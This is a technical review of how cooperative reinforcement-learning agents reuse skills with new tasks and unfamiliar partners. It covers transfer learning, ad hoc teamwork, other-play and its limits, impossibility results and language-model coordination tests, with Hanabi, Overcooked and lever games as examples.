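# Transfer learning, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination: reusing learned skills with new tasks and new partners

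## Three ways to reuse skills and what each assumes about partners

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is machine learning in which several agents, meaning programs or robots that choose actions, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In its cooperative form, all the agents receive the same reward. Designers usually train a team together on one task and then test the same team on the same task. Transfer learning, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination are three research strategies for cases where the task, the team or a single partner has changed and the designer wants to avoid retraining from scratch.

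Suppose a kitchen robot has learned to cook soup with a partner who fills the pots while the robot fetches dishes and serves. If the pair moves to a kitchen with the stove on the opposite wall, the robot's routes will be wrong, but the division of labour may still work. If the kitchen stays the same but a new partner also likes to serve, the robot's routes will still be correct, but both cooks may walk to the dish rack while a pot is only half full. More practice at carrying onions would not help, because the robot has the wrong expectations of the other cook.

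An agent can face a new task and a new partner at the same time, though most research varies only one of them. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats all these situations as cooperation in "open" environments, where factors that ordinary training holds fixed may change. It mentions one line of work that changes both the task and the partner, few-shot teamwork, in which agents adapt and collaborate in new tasks related to old ones.

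### The cooperative decision problem

At each moment the world is in some state, and each agent may see only part of it. Each agent receives a private observation and picks an action. The combined actions move the world into a new state and produce one shared reward. An agent may remember everything it has observed and done so far, and its policy is the rule that turns this memory into its next action.

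The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has $N$ agents. At time $t$ the state is $s_t$, agent $i$ observes $o_t^i$ and chooses $a_t^i$, and the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t = (a_t^1, \dots, a_t^N)$ determines both the probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ of each next state and the shared reward $r_t = R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$. Agent $i$ acts on its history $\tau_t^i = (o_0^i, a_0^i, \dots, o_t^i)$ through a policy $\pi_i(a \mid \tau_t^i)$, which gives a probability for each action. The team's expected return is

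$$J(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count.

$J$, on the left-hand side of this equation, takes all the policies as arguments, so a policy's score is defined only for a particular set of teammates and can change when they do. Everything that follows about partners comes from this dependence.

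### Self-play, cross-play and best responses

In self-play, one algorithm controls all the players, who learn together. For two players, it searches for the pair $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ with the highest $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Often several pairs tie for the highest value, and a training run finds one of them by chance. For two separate runs $A$ and $B$, the self-play score of run $A$ is $J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^A)$. The cross-play score is $J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^B)$, where the first player from run $A$ plays with the second player from run $B$. The difference between the two scores is the self-play to cross-play gap.

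Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of two robots that must swerve to avoid a collision. Self-play can teach one pair to swerve left and another to swerve right. Robots trained together always avoid the collision, but robots from independent training runs crash half the time.

Swerving left is a convention, a way of acting or signalling that works only because the partner follows it too. Conventions can be much less obvious. In the card game Hanabi, self-play agents have learned to use a hint about red or yellow to mean that the partner's newest card is safe to play, which a human newcomer would not guess. Silence can also have a meaning that strangers miss. If a partner always warns about a certain danger, no warning means the danger is absent, but only someone who knows the rule can infer this.

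Chess and Go programs also learn by self-play, but they don't fail against unfamiliar opponents. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why with two small decision trees. In the competitive game, the program plans for the opponent's best reply and expects a reward of 3, but it gets 7 when the human opponent errs. In the cooperative game, the program counts on the human to help it reach a reward of 8, but when the human takes the wrong branch both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. A partner's mistake lowers the whole team's reward, especially when the program's plan depends on the partner not making it. Optimal policies are also all interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games, but not necessarily in cooperative games, as the swerving robots show.

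The policy that earns the highest return with a given partner is the best response to that partner. Writing $\pi_{-e}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $e$,

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_{-e}) \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_{-e}).$$

When self-play converges, each player is a best response to the other, in the sense that neither can gain by changing alone. This makes the self-play score look good, but it also means the score predicts little about how either player will do with other partners. The gap between the self-play score and the score with other partners measures the loss in performance. It is useful only alongside the scores themselves, because two agents that never accomplish anything have a gap of zero.

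### Transfer learning: a new task

Da Silva and Costa (2019), in *A Survey on Transfer Learning for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe learning as a map from a body of knowledge $K$ to a policy. An agent that learns from scratch has only its own experience of the task at hand, $K^{\text{target}}$. Transfer adds knowledge from earlier tasks and from other agents:

$$K = K^{\text{target}} \cup K^{\text{source}} \cup K^{\text{agents}}.$$

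The added knowledge may be a whole policy, part of one (a skill such as "fetch a dish"), a value function (which estimates the future reward of an action), or raw records of experience. The designer has to choose which old task to draw on, how its states and actions correspond to those of the new one, and what to transfer. According to Da Silva and Costa, most methods address only one of these choices, and a human often makes the others.

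Teams add a difficulty that a lone learner does not face, because the number of agents can change. If a team grows from three agents to five, each agent may observe more teammates than its neural network was built to take as input. As one response, Yuan and colleagues describe networks whose structure does not depend on the number of agents.

Researchers judge transfer by comparing it with learning from scratch. Jumpstart is the improvement in performance at the start of training on the new task. Time to threshold is how long the agent takes to reach a fixed level of performance, and asymptotic performance is the level it eventually reaches. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a robot that reuses habits from an old kitchen might perform better at first than one learning from scratch, but worse by the end of training. Negative transfer occurs when old knowledge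 makes learning worse.

Task transfer methods can usually ignore unfamiliar partners, because the designer typically controls the whole team and can retrain all of it in the new setting. Knowledge may also pass between agents. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what an experienced agent can give a novice: advice on the next action, feedback on past choices, value estimates, or recorded experience. Learning from another agent in this way differs from learning to play with one, but the boundary is not sharp. Da Silva and Costa count "adapting to other agents" as a form of transfer and include ad hoc teamwork under it, reasoning that experience with old teammates can speed up coordination with new ones.

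### Ad hoc teamwork: a partner outside the designer's control

The founding statement of this problem is *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, by Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010). In their example, a cyclist falls in a park in a foreign country and several strangers rush to help. The strangers fully share a goal, but none of them knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and some have no common language. The paper's challenge to the field was to build a single agent that can work efficiently and robustly with teammates it has never met, on tasks to which every member can contribute. This agent, the only one the designer controls, is called the ego agent.

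Stone and colleagues also specified a test that uses a pool of competent potential teammates. Competent means that each belongs to at least one team from the pool whose expected score reaches a minimum $s_{\min}$ on every task. To compare two candidate agents, the experimenter draws a task and a team that meets the minimum, removes one member at random, and tries each candidate in the empty place. After many rounds, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc team player. The candidates know in advance what kinds of teammate the pool contains but not which ones they will meet in a given round. The result applies only to that pool and set of tasks, so the ranking might reverse if reckless teammates replaced cautious ones.

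*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions of ad hoc teamwork: no coordination in advance, no control over the teammates, and a common objective. It allows teammates to have private goals that do not conflict with the shared one, and to learn during play by their own methods. In practice, most teammates are simpler. According to *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), they follow hand-written rules or policies whose training has already ended, and much of the ego agent's problem is to work out quickly which kind of partner it has. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language models, which have to reach agreement with unfamiliar partners in ordinary language, without shared training or an agreed protocol.

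Current experiments have a standard shape. The researcher builds a partner population, trains the ego agent with it, and then measures the average return with held-out partners, which were in neither the training population nor the set used for tuning. Raw averages can mislead, because a low score may only mean that the partner was weak. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for this research, therefore reports the fraction

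$$\frac{J(\pi_e, \pi_{-e})}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_{-e}), \pi_{-e})},$$

the ego agent's return divided by what a best response would earn with the same partner. Forty points with a partner who allows at most fifty gives 0.8; forty points with a partner who allows two hundred gives 0.2. Exact best responses are out of reach in large games, so the denominator is an estimate.

### Zero-shot coordination: partners from the same algorithm

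In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) changed the question to which learning algorithm several designers should agree on beforehand if they cannot train their agents together or agree on particular policies. The designers might be rival makers of self-driving cars, which will meet on the road in situations nobody has foreseen.

Treutlein and colleagues describe the resulting test. Each designer runs the common algorithm to get policies for the whole team, keeps one agent and discards the rest. The remaining agents then play one episode together. For two players, the algorithm should maximize the expected value of $J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are two independent runs of it. The designers share no labels for states, observations and actions, so they cannot agree on "the left lever" or "the red card" by name.

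The agents' policies stay fixed at test time, but each agent can still respond to what its partner did three moves ago, because a policy acts on the whole history. Treutlein and colleagues point out that in many settings the best policies establish conventions during an episode.

Zero-shot coordination differs from ad hoc teamwork mainly in what it assumes about the partner. An ad hoc agent has to work as well as it can with any partner, including one with arbitrary habits. Hu and colleagues assume that the partner has also prepared for strangers, by the same method. The two problems can call for different behaviour even in a game as simple as choosing matching levers.

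| | Transfer learning | Ad hoc teamwork | Zero-shot coordination (narrow sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the agent reuses** | Weights, value functions, skills or demonstrations from a source task | Experience with a partner population, sometimes with explicit models of partner types | A policy from separate training on the same task |
| **What the designer knows about the partner** | Usually everything, since the whole team is under the designer's control | That it is competent and shares the goal | That it comes from a separate run of the same algorithm |
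| **Who may still learn at test time** | The whole team, on the target task | The ego agent, and partners by methods of their own | Nobody, though fixed policies can react to the history |
| **Measure of success** | Jumpstart, time to threshold and final performance, compared with learning from scratch | Return with held-out partners, often as a fraction of the best-response return | Cross-play score and its distance from the self-play score |

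### One name for two problems

The last column of the table includes the words "narrow sense" because many authors use "zero-shot coordination" more loosely, for any test in which an agent plays with an unseen partner, human or machine, without having practised with it first. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) uses the term for play with people, who have not run any learning algorithm. Yuan and colleagues also use it for training agents to cooperate with unseen teammates in general. The ambiguity goes back to Hu and colleagues, who introduce the problem as coordinating with new partners such as humans but define it in terms of the common algorithm.

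Other papers use these terms differently. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. *CooT* (2025) also places it within ad hoc teamwork, but as the part in which agents do not adapt during play. Da Silva and Costa use "zero-shot learning" to mean tackling a new task without training on it, which is unrelated to partners.

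The distinction between the two senses matters because results in one do not carry over to the other. An algorithm whose cross-play score nearly equals its self-play score succeeds in the narrow sense. But this is weak evidence about how it will do with human partners, because people did not run the algorithm and may do things that none of its runs ever produced. Similarly, a theorem that an algorithm is optimal covers only partners who use it, so it guarantees nothing about play with people, and a poor result with people does not refute it. Conversely, an agent that coordinates well with a variety of unfamiliar partners is not necessarily what two designers should both adopt if their agents are to meet each other.

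### Hanabi and Overcooked

Two games recur throughout the experiments, and they make different demands.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. Players see every hand except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or tries to play one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match. It costs one of eight information tokens; a discard wins a token back, and so does completing a stack. Playing a wrong card costs the team one of three lives. The score is one point per card on the stacks, with a maximum of 25, and it falls to zero if all three lives go. (Much early research counted the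 cards played before the failure instead, so older scores are not always comparable.)

Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few for a team to give the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore also infer what their partner intended by a hint. If a partner points out a single red card when a red 1 would be useful, the card is probably a red 1, since there was little other reason to mention it. Because players rely on such inferences, conventions develop easily in Hanabi, including very strange ones.

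Bard and colleagues proposed a self-play challenge and an ad hoc challenge. In the ad hoc challenge, the agent sees ten games that its future teammates have played among themselves, then joins them for one game. In the narrow zero-shot test, the agent sees no games by its teammates beforehand. A score under one protocol is weak evidence of how well an agent would do under the other, even though the cards are the same.

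The kitchen game comes from Carroll and colleagues, who simplified the commercial video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small grid, and each can move in four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. A round lasted 400 steps in the original experiments. There is no fixed maximum score, since a better team delivers more soup. Some later versions add tomatoes or use them instead of onions.

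Carroll and colleagues built five kitchens. *Cramped Room* is so tight that the cooks easily collide, and in *Coordination Ring* they have to get around a loop without blocking each other. In *Asymmetric Advantages*, the cooks do better when each does the jobs closest to them. In *Forced Coordination*, neither cook can finish a dish alone. In *Counter Circuit*, the cooks do better by passing onions across the counter than by carrying them around it.

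Both cooks in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, as *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) notes, but they cannot see each other's plans. Carroll and colleagues describe a situation in which a human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the program faces a pot that still needs an onion. The layout makes it best for the human to add the onion and for the program to serve, but the human is visibly about to pick up a dish. A program that expects perfect play assumes the human will turn around for the onion, so it keeps walking towards the dishes and the pot stays unfilled. Overcooked mostly tests whether partners can anticipate each other's movements and share out the work, whereas Hanabi tests whether they understand each other's signals, so an agent could be good at one and very bad at the other.

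### What each kind of evidence can answer

Proofs can establish the best performance that separately trained agents could achieve, given exact assumptions about what their designers share, but they can't establish whether real partners satisfy those assumptions. Transfer experiments compare learning with and without old knowledge, on a new task or in a larger team. Because the designer usually controls the team, these experiments provide far more evidence about new tasks than about unfamiliar partners. Experiments with libraries of known partners test whether an ego agent can recognise its teammate's type and choose a suitable response. They can also show what happens when the teammate fits no type in the library.

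Cross-play experiments test whether separate runs of one algorithm are compatible. To learn why an agent works well with unfamiliar partners, researchers have to vary the training partners and the training environments separately, and check whether the benchmarks allow simpler explanations of earlier results. A failure that looks like a clash of conventions might come from a gap in state coverage, where the partner led the agent into situations it had never met in training. Experiments on adaptation during play measure how much partners can recover from a bad start over a few rounds together.

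Only studies with human partners directly test whether people do better with one agent than with another. Because such studies are slow and expensive, many researchers instead use a human proxy, a policy trained on records of human play. Carroll and colleagues collected about sixteen recorded games between people for each kitchen and split them in two. They used one half to build a model of human play for agents to train with, and the other to build a separate proxy for testing. This split guards against an agent that has merely memorised its test partner, but the proxy may still play unlike people, a considerable risk when each model is trained on so few games.

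## Proofs about coordination between agents trained apart

The smallest game in this literature has two players and ten levers. Each player pulls one lever without seeing the other's choice, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. If the levers look alike and all have a reward of 1, two strangers can only choose at random, which gives them an average reward of 1/10. Hu and colleagues lowered the reward for one lever to 0.9 and left the other nine at 1.

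A pair that learns by self-play has no reason to use the 0.9 lever, because it can always settle on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1. It settles on one of the nine by chance, so two players from separate runs pull the same lever one time in nine and earn 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. If both pulled the 0.9 lever, they would earn 0.9 every time. That lever would be the better choice for players from separate runs as long as its reward was above 1/9.

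Suppose a designer now trains an ad hoc ego agent with a large population of these self-play agents. About a ninth of the population pulls each of the nine levers, and nobody pulls the 0.9 lever. The ego agent earns 1/9 from any of the nine and would earn nothing from the 0.9 lever, so its best response also earns only 1/9. Treutlein and colleagues use this case to separate the two problems, because the ad hoc agent should pull one of the nine levers while the zero-shot agent should pull the 0.9 lever.

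Both recommendations are reasonable because they apply to different partners. If a fraction $p$ of partners pull the odd lever and the rest choose evenly among the other nine, pulling the odd lever earns $0.9p$ on average and pulling any other earns $(1-p)/9$. The odd lever is better once $p$ exceeds 10/91, or about 11%. A designer of ad hoc agents has to take $p$ as given, but designers who agree on a learning algorithm in advance can set it to 1.

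### Symmetries and the other-play objective

A person sees at once that nine of the levers are interchangeable and one is not. For an algorithm to use this fact in any game, it needs a definition of "interchangeable". Hu and colleagues call a relabelling $\phi$ a symmetry if it renames the states, actions and observations one for one and leaves the game exactly as it was:

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(\mathbf{a})) = P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}), \qquad R(\phi(s), \phi(\mathbf{a})) = R(s, \mathbf{a}),$$

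with the same condition on the probability of each observation. If a robot's goal lies in the exact centre of a room, flipping the room top to bottom is a symmetry, provided "up" and "down" also trade places among the robot's actions. In Hanabi, swapping red and blue throughout is a symmetry. The lever game has 362,880 of them, one for every way to shuffle the nine equal levers, and all of them leave the 0.9 lever where it is.

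A symmetry can also relabel a policy. The relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ does in the renamed situation whatever $\pi$ did in the original one, so a Hanabi player who hints "red" to mean "play this card" becomes one who hints "blue". Writing $\Phi$ for the set of all symmetries, the other-play objective is

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

the expected return when the partner's policy is relabelled by a symmetry drawn uniformly at random. In the lever game, if both players pull the odd lever with probability $q$ and one of the others with probability $1-q$, this comes to

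$$J_{\mathrm{OP}} = 0.9\,q^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-q)^2.$$

The value is 1/9 at $q=0$ and 0.9 at $q=1$, and every mixture is worse than always pulling the odd lever. An ordinary learning algorithm can maximise this objective if each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every training episode. A convention that depends on a particular colour or lever then fails during training, when the agents can still unlearn it. In Hu and colleagues' lever experiment, other-play agents earned 0.9 both with their training partners and with agents from other runs. Self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

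### The argument that other-play is the best rule

Hu and colleagues also argued that other-play is the best learning rule for all designers to adopt. Their argument starts from two simple facts. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so $J(\phi(\pi_1), \phi(\pi_2)) = J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. And a random relabelling followed by a fixed one is still a random relabelling. Together, these facts give

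$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2 \sim \Phi}\big[J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_2(\pi_2))\big].$$

The other-play value of a policy is the expected return two players get when each independently draws a random relabelling of its own part of the policy and plays the relabelled version.

The proof also assumes that the designers share no labels, so an algorithm cannot favour one lever over another by name and must produce all the relabelled versions of a policy with equal probability. Whatever algorithm the designers agree on, their agents will in effect play a uniform mixture over relabellings, and other-play finds the mixture with the highest return. Hu and colleagues concluded that a designer whose counterpart uses other-play can do no better than to use it too, and that no other shared rule achieves a higher return.

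### Two best policies that do not fit together

Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the argument when they formalized the problem. Their label-free coordination game adds random relabelling to the zero-shot test. Each designer trains on a randomly relabelled copy of the decision problem, and the policies are translated back into the original labels before the agents meet. The label-free coordination problem is to find the single algorithm that achieves the highest reward when every designer uses it.

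Random relabelling protects an agent against relabelled versions of its own policy, but not when two training runs find policies that both maximise the objective and are not relabellings of each other. Hu and colleagues had tacitly assumed that this cannot happen.

Treutlein and colleagues' counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. Before the second round, each sees what the other pulled in the first. The levers are interchangeable, so in the first round both players can only choose at random, and they match half the time. After a match, they can both repeat the lever they just pulled or both switch to the other one. Either plan guarantees a match in the second round. Relabelling the levers does not turn one plan into the other, because the same relabelling applies to both rounds, so "repeat"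 remains "repeat" whatever the levers are called.

If the players fail to match in the first round, neither plan can help them. The players are interchangeable too, so each must repeat its own lever with the same probability $p$. Their expected reward in the second round is then $-(2p-1)^2$, which is at most 0, and they reach 0 by tossing a coin. Writing $\pi^R$ for the repeating policy and $\pi^S$ for the switching one, the returns are

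$$J(\pi^R_1, \pi^R_2) = J(\pi^S_1, \pi^S_2) = \tfrac12(1+1) + \tfrac12(-1+0) = \tfrac12,$$

$$J(\pi^R_1, \pi^S_2) = \tfrac12(1-1) + \tfrac12(-1+0) = -\tfrac12.$$

Repeating and switching both maximise the other-play objective, but a repeater paired with a switcher always succeeds in the first round and fails in the second. An algorithm that sometimes learns one policy and sometimes the other therefore satisfies the definition of other-play but is not optimal. In practice, 51% of 320 neural network training runs learned to repeat and 49% learned to switch. The average cross-play score was -0.03, close to the 0 expected from an even split. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that this flaw, and not just imperfect training, may explain part of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores that remains in Hanabi with basic other-play.

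The problem disappears with ten levers. After a match, the players could switch to any of the nine other levers but have no way to choose the same one, so repeating is the only good plan. An older theory of how players choose between equilibria, by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, does worse in this game. When Treutlein and colleagues translate the game into that theory's terms, the levers can be relabelled separately in each round, so "the lever we both pulled last time" means nothing in the second round and the players have to guess again. The older theory has so many symmetries that it rules out repeating, whereas other-play has too few to coordinate strangers in the two-lever game.

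### Tie-breaking, and why it misses the point

Designers could fix this problem by agreeing on how to choose between equally good policies. Sharing a random seed for training would not achieve this, because relabelling the game changes the training data, which has much the same effect as changing the seed. Treutlein and colleagues instead have each designer train several other-play policies and keep the one that scores highest on a shared tie-breaking function, which must rank policies the same way whatever labels the designer uses.

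Treutlein and colleagues built the tie-breaking function from a neural network with random weights that all designers share. Before a record of play enters the network, a program replaces each name with a number that depends only on when the item first appeared and whether it came back, so that "left, left" and "right, right" become identical. The network turns each record into an arbitrary number, and a policy's score is the average of these numbers over many episodes. With one candidate policy per designer, which is plain other-play, the cross-play score in the two-lever game was -0.03. It rose to 0.14 with two candidates, 0.48 with four and 0.50, the theoretical maximum, with eight. They also proved that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free problem, and that no designer can gain by being the only one to abandon it.

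They conclude that the label-free problem is the wrong problem, rather than recommending the method. The network's weights are random, so its ranking of strategies is too. Of 20 such networks, only four ranked repeating a successful lever choice above switching, though most people would find repeating more natural. Designers who all use the same one of the other sixteen will coordinate perfectly on switching levers, but only because they agreed on a file of random numbers. Zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid this sort of arbitrary convention between agents, and here the designers have to share one instead.

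A second game shows that ties are not the only problem. It has three rounds, and the first two work much like the two-lever game. In the third, only the first player's choice affects the reward. This round is unrelated to the others, but it makes the players distinguishable, so after a mismatch the best policies under the other-play objective have one player switch levers while the other repeats. Such a policy earns 2 with a partner who follows the same plan. But the game gives no basis for choosing which player switches, and the training runs divided into four incompatible groups, with an average cross-play score of 0.90. A policy in which both players repeat after a match and toss coins after a mismatch would earn 1.5 with any partner who reasoned the same way. No optimal solution to the label-free problem can use it, because it scores less than 2.

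Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose a stricter setting, in which designers may share high-level ideas for an algorithm but no code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague and that they have not formalized it.

Another option is to change what counts as a symmetry. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) lets any chosen group of relabellings transform the partner's policy. If the group contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, other-play reduces to self-play. If it contains every one-to-one mapping between policies, the partner effectively acts at random, and the agent learns to play with an incompetent partner. Muglich and colleagues use relabellings that turn the best self-play policies into other best self-play policies, even if they alter the game itself. For example, matching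 on one action might give a reward of 1 immediately, while matching on another gives the same reward a step later. Swapping the two actions changes when the reward arrives, so it is not a symmetry in the original sense, but agents trained apart can still fail to agree on which action to take. Agents trained with this larger group had better cross-play scores than agents trained with the game's own symmetries.

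This does not restore the proof of optimality. As Muglich and colleagues acknowledge, the best policies can still fall into incompatible classes. Designers could also cheat by choosing a group tailored to one favourite policy in one game, which would meet both of the paper's formal criteria for a good group. Muglich and colleagues rule this out because a learning rule has to be general, a requirement that is sensible but again informal.

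Symmetry can also leave players with no basis for choosing the same option, as with ten levers that all give a reward of 1. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes this point about objects that remain interchangeable throughout an episode. It addresses the problem by giving the agents an extra cue based on what both are attending to at the time.

### When the designers do not know the exact game

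The results so far assume that the game is common knowledge, meaning that every designer knows it exactly, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for agents that learn in simulation, this requires all designers to have identical copies of the simulator. Robots from several manufacturers that meet in an earthquake zone are unlikely to satisfy this requirement.

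In the noisy version, nature draws a true game $E$ from a known distribution, and the agents must coordinate in $E$ although each agent $i$ sees only its own distorted copy $E_i$. One of the test games has three levers whose true payoffs vary around 5, and the players lose 2 if they pull different ones. Suppose the first lever pays 6.1 and the second 5.9 in one player's copy. The second may pay more than the first in the partner's copy, so "pull the best lever" is no longer a safe rule, even though both players want the same thing.

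Anwar and colleagues show that this problem reduces to the standard one. They build a larger game whose state is the pair $(s, E)$ and in which agent $i$ privately observes $(o^i, E_i)$. This turns uncertainty about the rules into uncertainty about the state, which ordinary algorithms already handle. The larger game is also common knowledge. Other-play can therefore run on it unchanged.

Self-play agents did badly in these games with partners they hadn't trained with. Agents trained on noisy copies of the games did well when their partner's information was as noisy as they expected. But when one agent had much better information than the other, the pair did only as well as if both had the worse information. Training with many noise levels fixed this in a 16-round version of the lever game, where each player sees the other's last move. A player with very poor information could follow one with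 perfect information, and the pair did about as well as two well-informed players. The extra training made little difference in a single round, where there is no earlier move to follow.

The reduction still needs a kind of common knowledge, because the designers must know the distribution of games and the amount of noise in each other's information. In the 16-round game, agents tolerated errors in both but depended more heavily on how their partner had trained. Pairs in which only one agent had trained with varied noise did hardly any better than pairs in which neither had, so a designer gains little by preparing for noise if the partner's designer has not.

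### Partners who keep adapting

For ad hoc teamwork, where the partner may not have used other-play, the main theoretical result is negative. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) considers two players, Alice and Bob, who repeat the same simple game forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy, and Bob may react to anything she does. Her regret is the long-run average payoff of the best fixed action she could have chosen from the start, minus the average she actually gets. A learning algorithm with no regret against any Bob would be an ideal ad hoc teammate.

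No such algorithm exists if Bob holds grudges. Suppose that matching actions pay 2, mismatches pay 0, and Bob also has a safe action that always pays 1. One possible Bob plays the first action until Alice deviates from it, then plays safe forever. Another does the same with the second action. Alice cannot tell which Bob she faces until she has made her first move, and if that move is wrong, he plays safe from then on. The best she can guarantee is an average of 3/2, by tossing a coin, although she could get 2 with either Bob if she knew which one she faced.

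Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem is more surprising because it concerns a forgiving Bob. Whatever Alice has done so far, if she commits to a fixed action, she will eventually get the same long-run average as if she had played it from the start. Some earlier algorithms do guarantee no regret, but only if there is a fixed limit on how long she must wait to find out what an action is worth. Some reasonable partners violate this condition, such as a Bob who uses fictitious play, a classic learning rule in which he responds to the average of everything Alice has done. If she has pulled the first lever a thousand times, she must pull the second more than a thousand times before he changes his mind, and the wait grows with the length of their history.

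The theorem uses a lever game with $N$ levers, in which a match pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. For any learning algorithm Alice might use, with $N \geq 3$, there is a forgiving Bob with whom her regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. For ten levers the bound is about 0.32, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of levers grows.

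The proof constructs a bad partner, Bob, for each of Alice's two possible long-run behaviors. If she always eventually settles on a lever, Bob pulls levers at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he copies her on the next round only if she pulls the lever she was least likely to choose, and otherwise keeps pulling at random. She will probably stay with a lever that yields $1/N$ on average and never discover the one that yields 1. If she never stops exploring, Bob predicts how long she will stay with her current lever, pulls at random until that time has almost certainly passed, and would copy her from then on. Every lever would yield 1 if she stayed with it long enough, but she always switches too soon. If an algorithm might do either, one of the two Bobs still causes the regret in the formula.

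Both constructions require a Bob who knows Alice's algorithm in detail and times his behaviour to frustrate it, which would be unusual for a teammate. For algorithms that may or may not settle, the required Bob might be impossible to program, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every computable forgiving partner. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that ordinary adaptive partners will cause trouble, but it does establish that assuming a cooperative and forgiving partner is not enough to guarantee success. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest also assuming that Bob adapts only where this makes sense given his beliefs about Alice, or that he reasons about her reasoning only to a limited depth, but they did not develop algorithms for either assumption.

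### From theorems to networks and people

A proof that a policy maximises an objective does not show that training will find it. Treutlein and colleagues found that a small share of their networks got stuck on worse policies in the three-round lever game until the team added a reward for randomness. Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, and Muglich and colleagues note that finding them automatically in large games can take an infeasible amount of computation. A counterexample is less fragile, because two incompatible policies are enough to refute a general claim of optimality, and trained networks found both in the lever games. But it does not show how often such games arise outside the papers that introduced them.

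The assumption about labels makes the theorems hard to apply to people. Hu and colleagues contrast their problem with a puzzle by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two friends lose each other in New York City and have to guess where to meet. People solve such puzzles with landmarks and shared habits, which the label-free setting excludes by definition. If two people faced ten levers in a row, they might both pull the leftmost and earn 1, more than the "optimal" 0.9, or one might pull the leftmost and the other the odd one, and they would earn nothing. We cannot tell from the theorems which outcome is more likely.

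Language models are an intermediate case, since they read a description of the game in words and can use the names of things. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light as a free signal, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The light could mean either animal, so strangers should remove the wall, which guarantees them 5. Many models used the light instead. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning but chose "cat", while GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated "dog" as the natural reading.

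Some smaller models, such as Qwen3-14B, almost always chose the safe option, and greater capability did not reliably help. GPT models removed the wall more often when the signal was described as a red or blue light, although the payoffs were the same. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

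As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave every model the same short text of general advice on coordinating with strangers. Pairs of different models then consistently removed the wall and earned 5. This approach resembles the informal setting that Treutlein and colleagues proposed, in which designers share only principles.

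## Experiments that transfer policies to new tasks and team sizes

An agent that has learned one task can reuse several kinds of knowledge that might help with the next. Da Silva and Costa's survey lists more than a dozen, and the most detailed are often the hardest to transfer. For example, a value function that rates the spot beside the left-hand stove highly is useless once the stove is on the right. Skills and abstract policies remain useful after more kinds of change. Abstract policies refer to relations between things ("go to the nearest empty pot") rather than fixed positions. An agent can also keep a model of how its world works, or just a bias towards its old actions while it explores. A bias carries little information, but it does little harm because its influence fades quickly when the old actions turn out badly.

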